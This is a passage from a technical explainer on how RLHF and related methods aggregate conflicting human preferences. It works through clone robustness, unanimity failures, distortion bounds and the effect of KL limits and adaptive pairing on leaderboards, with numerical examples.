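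Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the method into Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the example, response a would then come first under any μ that includes all three responses. But a majority of 51 percent would count as much as one of 99 percent.

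### Near-duplicate responses

Each wording of the same answer can enter the dataset as a separate response. Gölz and colleagues note that copying a response many times has the same effect as raising its probability under μ. In the equal-sampling case, b leads. If we add two paraphrases of b that users like exactly as much as the original, making five texts in total, a takes the lead. Its score rises to 2.85/5 = 0.57 because it is now compared with b more often and usually wins, while the score of each version of b falls to 2.80/5 = 0.56.

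Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proposed a standard that rules this out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. If someone adds a response very close to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same reward, and the rewards of the other responses should barely change. They proved that the usual fit fails this standard even when the win rates are known perfectly.

Their repair gives each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. For example, if responses are points in a square with sides of length 1 and the dataset has three, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1) gives the copy a weight of 0.395 and reduces the original's to 0.025, while the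 other two change only to 0.34 and 0.24. The uneven split between the copy and the original doesn't matter, because users feel almost the same about both. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted fit meets their standard as long as users' rewards change gradually from one response to the next.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried both the usual fit and the weighted fit on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of judge, who valued food, art and romance differently. With the usual fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but adding near-duplicates put art first. The weighted fit gave each topic roughly the same reward on both datasets. The test used only one prompt and simulated judges, and they do not claim to know how common the problem is in real data.

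The weighted fit also ranks responses by a Borda score, but it uses the new weights in place of μ, so a chosen distribution replaces an accidental one. Someone has to choose the space of responses to spread the weight over and the measure of closeness, and Halpern and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only relative to those choices. An even spread over an abstract space also has no particular connection to π_ref.

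### Ranking a pair against unanimous opinion

If a reward model can score each response independently, it ranks x above y whenever every user values x more than y. In that case x does better than y against any third response, so x has the higher Borda score whatever μ is. Real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters, so they can't set each score independently and may rank y above x even when every user values x more.

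Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for linear rewards, which multiply each feature of a response by a weight and add up the results. One can build such a reward model by freezing a language model's internal representation of a response and training only a final layer on top. Their proof uses six responses with two features each, and it is easiest to follow with numbers filled in:

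| Response | Features | Near-copy | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | (2, 1) | d′ | (1.9, 1) |
| e | (1, 1) | e′ | (0.9, 1) |
| f | (0, 0) | f′ | (−0.1, 0.05) |

Sixty percent of users rank the options d, d′, e, e′, f′, f from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them f′, f, e′, e, d′, d. Everyone prefers f′ to f. Each group's ranking fits a linear reward perfectly, for instance with weights of (1, 3) for the majority and (−1, 0) for the minority.

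A Bradley–Terry fit to all the comparisons, with each pair counted equally, gives weights of about (0.22, 0.09). These weights give f a score of 0 and f′ a score of about −0.02, so the reward model ranks f above f′ even though every user prefers f′. The first weight is positive because most of the comparisons are between responses that differ a lot in the first feature, and the majority likes more of it. f′ has slightly less of that feature than f. Majority users still prefer f′ because they give the second feature a large weight, but the minority's comparisons lower that weight in the fit. Raising it enough to rank f′ above f would worsen the fit on the other pairs, and f against f′ is only one pair in fifteen. If judges compared f and f′ far more often, the fit would rank f′ higher, so the result depends on μ here as well.

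Ge and colleagues showed that this can happen with any loss in a broad convex family that includes the usual loss. The same construction also violates a second standard, which requires the reward to rank every pair as the majority does whenever some linear reward can do so. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the unanimity failure to richer reward models.

A different fitting rule avoids both failures. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward can still put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. Ge and colleagues present this rule as theory and do not claim that it trains better models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm, which produced fewer violations of the two standards than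 the linear Bradley–Terry fit on synthetic and real preference data.

It is hard to say how much this matters for large reward models, which have thousands of features instead of two. Developers also usually train those features along with the final layer. With enough independent features, a linear model can assign any scores to any small set of responses, and the failure disappears for that set. No model has enough features to do this for all possible texts, but unanimous preferences are rare. The result is most useful as a warning that a theorem may not hold for the network a developer trains if it assumes that each response's score can be set independently.

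### What comparisons leave out

Even a perfect record of which responses users prefer omits how strongly they prefer them. How often a user picks the better response is not proportional to the strength of the preference, because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. At a choice sharpness of β = 5, a user whose utilities for two responses differ by 0.1 picks the better one 62 percent of the time, 12 points above chance. A user whose utilities differ by 1 picks it 99 percent of the time, 49 points above chance, so a gap ten times as large has only about four times the effect on the win rate.

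Gölz and colleagues use this to build populations with different utilities but the same win rates. In a version with two responses, about 20 percent of users value x at 1 and y at 0, while the other 80 percent value y at 0.1 and x at 0. At β = 5, each response wins half the time, yet x has an average utility of about 0.20 and y only 0.08. Swapping x and y in everyone's utilities leaves the win rates at 50 percent but makes y the better response. If each user contributes a single comparison, the data from the two populations look exactly alike, so any method can only guess which response is better, and some loss of average utility is unavoidable.

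Procaccia and colleagues proved a similar result for estimating the average reward. Even with unlimited data from two users comparing two responses, any method's estimate can be off by an arbitrarily large amount if rewards have no upper limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the estimated order of responses can also be wrong, even when users choose without noise. The problem would disappear if the probability of choosing a response increased linearly with the utility gap between it and the alternative, because the average gap could then be calculated from the average win rate.

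A large group with a mild preference can outweigh a small group with a great deal at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention it less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but leaves some students unaware of how they could afford college.

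*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a numerical example of such a case. Suppose that 70 percent of users value a response at 1 and the rest value it at −M, while everyone values the alternative at 0. With β = 1, users choose the response at least 51 percent of the time however large M is, so the fitted reward ranks it above the alternative. Its average utility is 0.7 − 0.3·M, which is negative once M is above 2.33 and falls without limit as M grows.

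They also showed that, for linear utilities and under a technical assumption about how the compared responses differ, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of users' preferences. Users whose choices are more predictable get less weight. A user's weight is the average of q·(1 − q) over the pairs, where q is the chance that this user picks the first response. Someone who chooses at random has a weight of 0.25, while someone who is 99 percent sure on every pair has a weight of about 0.01. Siththaranjan and colleagues are less certain that this is a fault. They agree that it disadvantages the low-income students, but note that catering to the users with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

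Under some assumptions, comparisons reveal which response has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ordinary fit ranks responses correctly if users' deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. Aouad and colleagues assume only symmetry, meaning that deviations above and below the average are equally common. A response then wins more than half its comparisons against another exactly when its average utility is higher. Their sign estimator therefore picks the reward that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of the size of the reward gaps. In the earlier example, it would rank a first under any μ that includes a, b and c.

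In a simulation with language-model personas calibrated to real people, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 percent to 8 percent. But symmetry fails in the most concerning cases. In the 70/30 example, the sign estimator picks the same harmful response as the ordinary fit, because that response wins most of its comparisons.

More information from each person would help. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two comparisons per user, instead of one, can be enough to identify the types of user in a population, given some assumptions about its structure. How long a judge takes to decide can also indicate how strong their preference is.

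A developer can at least find out where users disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a distribution of scores to each response, rather than a single score, and calculated the share of total variation due to differences between responses. In one version of their method, that share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, although the comparisons were not labelled by dataset. They then judged each response by the low end of its distribution. In the best version, this cut the share of trick prompts for which the combined reward favoured the harmful response from 25.1 percent to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points.

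## Distortion: the average utility lost, and the part no method avoids

Comparisons do not record how much users value a response, so any method that learns from them can choose a worse response over a better one. Distortion measures how much such mistakes can reduce average utility. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the idea in 2006 for elections, where voters care about candidates to different degrees but submit only rankings. A voting rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's average utility to that of the candidate the rule elects.

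Voting rules can lose utility because ballots don't record how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. Gölz and colleagues report that the worst-case loss of any deterministic rule grows at least with the square of the number of candidates, and that the Borda rule's loss is unbounded. Randomised rules do better, but their worst-case loss still grows with the square root of the number of candidates. A language model can write so many texts that, if each one is a candidate, such guarantees are worthless.

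### What the ratio compares

Gölz and colleagues adapt the definition to alignment. As before, users have utilities between 0 and 1 and choose with sharpness β. Random members of the population each compare one or more pairs, with both responses in a pair sampled independently from μ. The alignment method receives these choices, a reference policy and a KL limit τ, and returns a policy. Write U(y) for the average utility of response y across the population, and U(π) for the average utility of the responses that policy π gives. Then

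distortion = the worst case of U(best policy within the KL limit) / U(trained policy),

where the worst case runs over all populations, reference policies and KL limits, and the number of comparisons goes to infinity. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that for some population a policy within the same limit would give twice the average utility.

The best policy used in the ratio has to respect the limit on distance from the reference. Otherwise, the ratio would attribute utility lost because of the limit to the method. In the weekend example with a 10/90 reference, always suggesting the sea would give 1.4 times the average utility of the policy trained at λ = 1, even though no policy as close to the reference does better than the trained one.

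The limit τ on how far a policy may move from the reference must also be fixed in advance. If each method were compared only with policies that moved no further than its own, a method that returned the reference policy unchanged would be compared only with itself and would get a perfect score of 1, as Gölz and colleagues point out. A developer who sets the penalty λ instead of τ gets this weaker kind of guarantee. It is informative if training moves the policy a long way, but nearly uninformative if λ is so large that the policy hardly moves.

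### Trapping the win rate between two lines

Without a KL limit, any policy is allowed. The best policy always gives the response with the highest average utility, while RLHF always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, which is the Borda winner. Comparing the two requires relating win rates to average utilities, because the data contain win rates but not average utilities.

For a user who values x more than y, the probability of choosing x starts at one half when the utility gap is 0 and climbs to σ(β) when the gap is 1. Because the curve flattens as it rises, it lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope t = β/4, and above the straight line that joins its two ends, which has slope h = σ(β) − ½. At β = 4.6 these slopes are 1.15 and 0.49. From them follows the lemma on which all the bounds rest:

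h·U(x) − t·U(y) ≤ p(x beats y) − ½ ≤ t·U(x) − h·U(y).

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give a short proof in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. For the right-hand inequality, if a user prefers x, the chance of choosing it exceeds one half by at most t·(u(x) − u(y)). That is no more than t·u(x) − h·u(y), because h is at most t and utilities are never negative. If the user prefers y, the chance of choosing x falls short of one half by at least h·(u(y) − u(x)), and the same upper bound holds. Because the inequality holds for each user, it also holds on average, however much users disagree. Swapping x and y gives the left-hand inequality.

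The ratio of the two slopes measures how far the curve departs from a straight line:

K = t/h = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

K is close to 1 for small β and close to β/2 for large β. If users prefer a policy π's responses to those of the best policy π* at least half the time, the lemma gives 0 ≤ t·U(π) − h·U(π*), so the average utility of π* is at most K times that of π. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) meets this condition by design, because it trains towards a policy that no rival beats on average in pairwise comparisons.

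RLHF has no such guarantee, because the Borda winner w may lose to the best response y* in a direct comparison. It only has to do at least as well as y* against responses drawn from μ, so the lemma has to be used once for each of them:

Borda(w) − ½ ≤ t·U(w) − h·U(μ)

Borda(y*) − ½ ≥ h·U(y*) − t·U(μ)

Since w has the higher Borda score, h·U(y*) is at most t·U(w) + (t − h)·U(μ). To bound U(y*) in terms of U(w) alone, we also need to bound U(μ). Borda scores average one half over μ, so the winner's score is at least one half, and the first line then gives U(μ) ≤ K·U(w). Substituting this gives U(y*) ≤ K²·U(w). RLHF's loss therefore has a finite bound that does not depend on the number of possible responses.

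### A population no method can read

Gölz and colleagues illustrate the size of K with a hypothetical user who, when choosing between a response worth 1 and one worth 0, makes the wrong choice 1 percent of the time. This corresponds to β = log 99, or about 4.6, and gives K = 2.34. Their lower bound shows that no method that uses one comparison per user can guarantee a smaller loss.

Suppose a prompt has many possible responses, one of which is a. About 2.3 percent of users value a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.7 percent value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The small group picks a over any rival 99 percent of the time, and the large group, which barely cares, picks it 48.9 percent of the time. Together that makes

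0.023 · 0.99 + 0.977 · 0.489 ≈ 0.50.

Users are indifferent between any two of the remaining responses, so every win rate in the dataset is one half. Yet a has an average utility of about 0.0229, while each other response has an average utility of about 0.0098, lower by a factor of 2.34.

The data are fair coin flips whichever response is the special one, so no method can use them to identify a. With m responses, any method chooses at least one of them with probability no more than 1/m, and in the worst case that one is a. With two responses, a random guess loses a factor of 1.40. The factor is 2.07 with ten responses and 2.31 with a hundred, and it approaches 2.34 as the number grows. More users or a cleverer choice of pairs would not help. Brodkey and colleagues show that the bound holds even if the method picks each pair based on all earlier answers.

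The ratio hardly depends on the utilities being tiny. If the majority's mild preference is worth 0.1, as in the earlier two-response example, the ratio is still 2.30.

The ratio depends heavily on what counts as zero. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the first example would raise the top of the scale to 1.5 but change no one's behaviour, because choices depend only on the gaps between utilities. The averages would become 0.523 and 0.510, and the ratio would drop to 1.03. The theory assumes that a response with utility 0 is worth nothing to users, in which case they lose more than half of the utility they could have had. If such a response is instead merely the worst of several decent answers, they lose about 3 percent.

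It is also not obvious that a policy should serve *a*, which gives 2.3 percent of users exactly what they want and everyone else nothing. Distortion is a ratio of average utilities, so it doesn't measure how evenly utility is spread across users. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives every user a utility of 2, while another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, though many people would call the first response fairer. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient. Distortion doesn't measure variety either, so a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt can have a distortion of 1.

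### How much more RLHF can lose

K² is a ceiling for RLHF, and its true worst case could in principle be as low as K. Gölz and colleagues rule that out with a population of three types and three responses. At β = 4.6, one version looks like this:

| Share of users | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |
| Average utility | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

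Response a has the highest average utility, ties with b, and beats c with 50.7 percent of choices. But c beats b with 50.01 percent. If 99 percent of the responses that judges see are b, a response's Borda score depends almost entirely on how it does against b, so c scores highest. RLHF then always outputs c, although a has about 3.1 times its average utility. c's margin over b would be too small to detect in any real dataset. Raising the last value in the table to 0.011 makes that margin about ten times larger, and a still has 2.9 times the average utility of c.

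Choosing the utilities that maximise the ratio gives a lower bound for every β. For large β, this bound is (1 − o(1))·β, which is close to β in relative terms and about twice the unavoidable loss.

| β | Wrong choices between 1 and 0 | Unavoidable with one comparison per user (K) | RLHF's worst case is at least | RLHF's worst case is at most (K²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
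| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

When users often choose against their own preferences, RLHF is nearly as good as any method can be. As users become more consistent, RLHF falls further behind the best possible method. How far behind also becomes less certain, since the last two columns move apart. The same limits apply to Chatbot Arena, whose ranking uses the same fit. Gölz and colleagues note that the top-ranked model could be almost β times less useful to the average visitor than another model on the list.

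The ceiling also requires the two responses in each pair to be sampled independently. Suppose each response in a long chain narrowly beats the one before it but has a lower average utility. If judges almost always compare neighbours, the fitted reward rises along the whole chain, and RLHF picks the last and worst response. Gölz and colleagues prove that such chains exist for every β and that the loss then has no upper limit.

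### Why noisy users help

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because mistakes carry information about how much people care. A user who almost always picks x probably has a lot at stake, and one who picks it 52 percent of the time probably does not, so win rates in a large population partly reflect how strong people's preferences are. Gölz and colleagues compare this with an older model, by Caragiannis and Procaccia, in which each person votes for a candidate with a probability equal to that candidate's utility. Counting votes then estimates total utility without bias. The logistic curve makes this signal less accurate but does not remove it. As β grows, people come to choose the response they prefer every time, whatever the stakes, so the signal vanishes and the unbounded losses known from elections return.

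The finite bounds therefore depend on assuming that people make fewer mistakes as the utility gap widens, and that the same β applies to everyone. Some real choices don't fit these assumptions. A bored judge who clicks at random errs just as often when the utility gap is large, so their choices reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer one answer. Other judges may follow a firm rule, such as always preferring the answer without a factual error, even if they hardly care about the difference. The larger the share of such choices, the less reliable the bounds in the table above become.

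Noisier comparisons also require more data. The guarantees hold exactly only for unlimited comparisons, and the error terms for finite samples grow as β shrinks, even faster when some responses are rare. With one comparison per user, the guarantee for RLHF is uninformative until the number of comparisons is well above 1/p², where p is the probability of the rarest response under μ. If that response makes up a thousandth of what judges see, this means well over a million comparisons for a single prompt. Real reward models need far fewer because they generalise from similar prompts and responses, which this theory leaves out.

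### Learning more from each user

The unavoidable loss applies to datasets with one comparison per user. In the population with the hidden response a, asking each person to compare a with two different rivals helps identify it. If a user's errors are independent, 25.6 percent of users choose a both times, compared with 25.0 percent for any other response, the rate expected from coin flips. The excess comes from the small group that picks a nearly every time.

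Two comparisons per user show that users are split over a, but not whether a is the better choice on average. In a population with the sides reversed, 2.3 percent of users value a at 0 and everything else at 1, while the rest value a at 0.01 and everything else at 0. Here a is worse on average, yet 25.6 percent of users still pick it twice. A third comparison separates the two cases, because 13.6 percent of users choose a all three times in the original population and 13.1 percent do in the reversed one. Detecting a difference this small would take tens of thousands of users for one prompt.

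Standard reward training pools all comparisons without tracking who made them, so it cannot use these patterns however many comparisons are collected. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses to each rival in a head-to-head majority vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower bound of K holds, with any number of comparisons per user, for every method that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m. Both NLHF and RLHF without a KL limit meet this condition. If the large group's mild preference is worth slightly more than 0.01, response a becomes a Condorcet loser, although its average utility is still more than twice that of the others. To do better than K here, a method would have to serve everyone a response that loses every vote, which a developer might find hard to defend.

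Halpern and colleagues report that asking people for the best of three responses, instead of the better of two, can reveal nearly everything about how preferences vary, under suitable assumptions about their structure. They also explain that with a single comparison per user, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one that is evenly divided and feels strongly. A developer who cares about equality as well as the average would treat those two cases very differently. Once developers know the types of user, they can train for whatever balance between them they choose.

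A developer who knows something about each user can also stop giving everyone the same policy. Brodkey and colleagues imagine two equally common types of user who value opposite responses, each assigning 1 to one response and 0 to the other. Every shared policy has an average utility of 0.5, but a policy that gives each type the response it values reaches 1. Its distortion relative to the best shared policy is 0.5, below the minimum of 1 for any shared policy.

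Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), uses one comparison per user and a list of groups fixed in advance, which may overlap. With unlimited data, every group on the list loses at most a factor of K compared with the best single policy for that group. The NLHF guarantee covers only the population as a whole, so one group can do much worse. The factor lost approaches 1 for groups whose members share a favourite response, if the KL limit allows the policy to always give it. The worst case does not improve if the groups are unrelated to what people want, and small groups need more data.

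They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person from the ratings and measuring utility on ratings held back from training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF. Because the simulated comparisons behave as the theory assumes, the experiment tests the value of knowing the groups but not how real judges err. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among texts.

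## How a KL limit can make RLHF's loss exponential

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most K², which grows roughly with the square of the choice sharpness β. Gölz and colleagues proved that this bound no longer holds when the trained policy must stay close to a reference policy. For any number of responses greater than two, they construct a case for each β in which RLHF's distortion is e^Ω(β), meaning that for large β it is at least e^(kβ) for some constant k > 0.

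The best policy in the ratio must satisfy the same KL limit, so the exponential loss comes from how RLHF changes the policy within that limit.

### Three responses and a small minority

At β = 5, the construction can look like this:

| Share of users | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In general, the majority values a at 1/β. Response c is by far the best on average, and a is worth almost four times as much as b. Suppose 94 percent of the responses that judges see are c, 3 percent are a and 3 percent are b.

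Majority users nearly always pick c. They pick a over c 1.8 percent of the time and b over c 0.7 percent of the time. Minority users have no preference between a and c, so they pick a half the time, but they pick b over c 99.3 percent of the time. Across the population, users pick a over c 4.2 percent of the time and b over c 5.6 percent of the time.

The majority's preference for a over b has little effect on these figures because both responses are so far below c that the logistic curve is nearly flat there. The extra 0.2 of utility gains a only 1.1 points among the majority. Among the minority, b gains 49 points from that group's preference, which adds 2.5 points across the population even though the group is small.

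In a direct comparison, a beats b with 69.5 percent of choices. But judges rarely see that pair, which makes up less than 2 percent of the comparisons between different responses. The Borda scores are

a: 0.03·0.5 + 0.03·0.695 + 0.94·0.0421 ≈ 0.0754

b: 0.03·0.5 + 0.03·0.305 + 0.94·0.0560 ≈ 0.0768

so b gets the higher fitted reward. Solving for the rewards shows that nearly all the error falls on the rare pair:

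| | Users | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 69.5% | 49.4% |
| a beats c | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| b beats c | 5.6% | 5.0% |

Now suppose the reference policy gives a and b half the time each and c with a probability close to zero, and the KL limit is τ = log 2, or about 0.69. A policy that always gives a, or always gives b, has a KL divergence of log 2 from the reference policy, so the limit just allows it. Giving c often would far exceed the limit. RLHF therefore moves almost all the probability to b, for an average utility of 0.05, while the best policy within the limit gives a and achieves 0.19, which is 3.8 times as much.

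The two Borda scores are so close that telling them apart reliably would take millions of comparisons on this one prompt. With fewer, it is largely chance whether a or b gets the higher reward.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The loss depends on disagreement between users, on a preference-data distribution μ dominated by c, and on the KL limit.

If everyone had the same utilities, one set of scores would fit all three win rates. If those were the majority's utilities, a would score exactly 1 above b under any μ that includes all three responses, and RLHF would move the policy to a.

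Some error is unavoidable, and μ determines which pair it affects. With μ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), a has a Borda score of 0.153 and b has 0.125. The fit now predicts that a beats b 58 percent of the time, much closer to the truth, but it wrongly predicts that a beats c more often than b does (5.6 percent against 4.2 percent). This error is harmless here because both responses still score far below c. If a and b have equal shares, b scores higher than a only when c makes up more than about 93.3 percent of what judges see.

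If judges saw samples from the reference policy itself, a would lead by about 0.60 to 0.40. Gölz and colleagues left open how bad RLHF can be when μ and π_ref are the same. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between μ and π_ref.

Without the KL limit, RLHF would always give c, the best response, and have no loss. The reward model would still wrongly rank b above a, but this would not matter because RLHF would give neither. Under a tight limit, RLHF cannot choose c and must choose between a and b, which the reward model ranks wrongly. NLHF would choose a because it compares the policies within the limit directly with each other.

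The distribution μ can also be uniform, so that judges see every response equally often, if there are many copies of c. Gölz and colleagues use at least 4·e^β copies in their full proof, which is about 600 at β = 5. The copies can represent a whole kind of answer, such as correct solutions to a hard problem. A developer could create a similar situation by training a small model on a public dataset in which much stronger models wrote most of the responses. Most of the comparisons would then involve answers that the small model cannot write, and would give little information about how to rank the answers it can write.

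### How the loss grows with β

As β grows, a much smaller minority can still put b ahead of a. When μ puts almost all its weight on c, only the comparisons with c matter. A minority with share δ raises b's win rate against c by about δ/2 relative to a's. The majority's preference raises a's win rate relative to b's by about (e − 1)·e^(−β), because in the tail of the logistic curve each extra unit of β·u multiplies a small win rate by about e. The minority therefore needs a share of only about 3.4·e^(−β) to put b ahead.

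Only the minority values b, so b's average utility equals the minority's share, which shrinks exponentially as β grows. The average utility of a is close to 1/β, which shrinks more slowly. At the smallest workable minority, a's average utility is about e^β/(3.4·β) times b's.

| β | Smallest minority that can put b ahead | RLHF's loss in this construction | RLHF's ceiling without a KL limit (K²) |
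|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4.6 | 3.3% | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.016% | 640 | 25 |

With noisy users, the loss in this construction is no greater than RLHF can suffer without a KL limit. By β = 4.6 the loss has exceeded that maximum, and it rises very quickly as β increases further.

The conditions also become more extreme. At β = 10 with a minority of 0.02 percent, a has an average utility of 0.10 and b has 0.0002, so RLHF loses a factor of about 500. But a and b must each make up less than one in 21,000 of the responses that judges see. Against c, b wins 0.0245 percent of choices and a wins 0.0223 percent. Detecting that difference would take more comparisons than anyone could collect for one prompt, so losses in the hundreds would occur only in the limit of unlimited data. The example at β = 5 is more realistic, and there RLHF loses a factor of several.

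### How rare c has to be under the reference

The factor of 3.8 is for a reference policy that practically never gives c. If c is rare but not that rare, RLHF does better, because raising the probability of c is the best use of the divergence that the KL limit allows.

Let ε be the reference probability of c. Raising its probability to q uses roughly q·log(q/ε) of the divergence allowed. This amount grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so making even a very rare response somewhat common takes fairly little divergence. The fitted reward puts c about 2.95 above b, but b only 0.024 above a. RLHF would therefore give up most of its movement from a to b to make c a little more likely, which benefits users.

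Finding the exact optimum for μ = (0.03, 0.03, 0.94) and τ = log 2 gives the following:

| Reference probability of c | RLHF gives b | RLHF gives c | Average utility under RLHF | Best possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% | 17% | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| 1 in a million | 49% | 7% | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 57% | 2% | 0.12 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 86% | 0.2% | 0.07 | 0.19 | 2.7 |
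| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In their full proof, Gölz and colleagues set the KL limit at 1 and show that no policy within it can give c more than 2/log(1/ε) of the time. Halving that bound requires squaring ε, and the bound falls below 1 percent only when ε is below about 10⁻⁸⁷.

Such numbers can arise in language, since a particular text of a few hundred words can easily have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But c stands for every text of its kind, so ε is the chance that the reference writes any answer as good as c. If it writes one in a million attempts, the loss in this example is only about 20 percent.

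A more lopsided μ makes the construction less fragile. If almost every response that judges see is c, b's lead over a grows from 0.024 to 0.30. A reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ is then small enough to produce a loss of about 3.5.

Developers usually set a KL weight instead of a limit, and the difference matters a good deal in the main example. With λ = 0.1 and c effectively impossible, a reward gap of 0.024 moves the split between a and b only from 50/50 to 44/56. The best policy with the same divergence gives users about 1.15 times as much. Raising b to 99 percent would take a λ of about 0.005. With the larger gap of 0.30, λ = 0.1 is weak enough to produce b 95 percent of the time, and the best policy with the same divergence gives users 3.2 times as much.

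### Pairs whose two responses depend on each other

When the choice of one response in a pair can depend on the other, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound for any β, even if every pair has some chance of coming up. This is true even when the KL limit allows every policy.

Gölz and colleagues prove it with their chain of narrow wins and falling average utility. The population has three equally large groups, and at β = 5 the chain begins like this:

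| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Wins against the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.244 | 52.5% |

At each step, the group that values the current response most gets nothing from the next one. The other two groups each gain slightly less than half of what the first group loses. Total utility therefore falls, but two groups out of three prefer the new response. The new response is chosen more often overall because the logistic curve flattens, so the one large loss lowers its share of choices by less than the two smaller gains raise it.

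If judges almost always compare neighbouring responses, the reward model adds up these small wins and predicts that response 5 beats response 1 about 61 percent of the time. Users asked to choose between the two directly would choose response 5 only 41 percent of the time.

RLHF outputs the last response in the chain, so with five responses the loss is a factor of 1.4. By the fourteenth response, average utility has fallen to 0.142 and the loss is a factor of 2.4. Reaching a factor of ten takes more than 200 responses. Average utility keeps falling towards zero as the chain grows, so no single bound on the loss holds for chains of every length.

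The K² upper bound doesn't hold here because its proof relies on comparing every response with the same mixture μ. In the chain, responses are compared with different opponents, and beating a weak neighbour counts as much as beating a strong one. If judges compared every pair of the five responses equally often, the fit would rank all five correctly.

Preference datasets can resemble such a chain if developers collect them in rounds and each round compares a model's new responses only with those of the previous version. The first and latest versions are then never compared directly, so the reward model has to infer their order from the small differences between successive versions. Comparing several responses from the same model with one another also produces dependent pairs, though not necessarily a harmful chain.

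### Adaptive pairing on leaderboards

Leaderboards that rank language models by human votes often choose pairs in this way. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, list the usual reasons. A site may concentrate on closely ranked models to settle their order, show new models more often to assess them quickly, and favour the best models to keep visitors satisfied. Comparing close rivals makes sense if each model has a single true score, because those votes are the most informative. But when users disagree, comparing close rivals brings the data closer to the chain of neighbours.

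The theorem of Gölz and colleagues implies that some ways of pairing models on Chatbot Arena could make the gap in average utility between the top-ranked model and a better one arbitrarily large. They do not show that the site's actual pairing does this.

The available data confirm that Arena samples models unevenly. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million Arena votes and other records covering 243 models. The highest daily sampling rate for models from OpenAI or Google reached 34 percent, ten times the highest rate for developers such as the Allen Institute for AI. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to improve visitors' experience. Arena therefore disputes favouritism but confirms that a model's rank affects how often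 visitors see it.

Removing old models may matter more for the chain problem. Singh and colleagues found that the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, while officially listing only 47 as retired. A model that leaves the site can never be compared directly with one that arrives later, so the ranking has to connect them through models that overlapped with both.

Sargent and colleagues describe how to correct for uneven pairing by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability with which the site chose that pair. This weights every pair equally, so the ranking no longer depends on the site's pairing policy. The fit is then a Borda ranking again, and the K² ceiling applies. The correction still needs some random pairing, because a pair with no votes has nothing to reweight. Sargent and colleagues also use language models as cheap additional judges, but prove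 that unless those judges are perfect, they cannot entirely replace random human comparisons.

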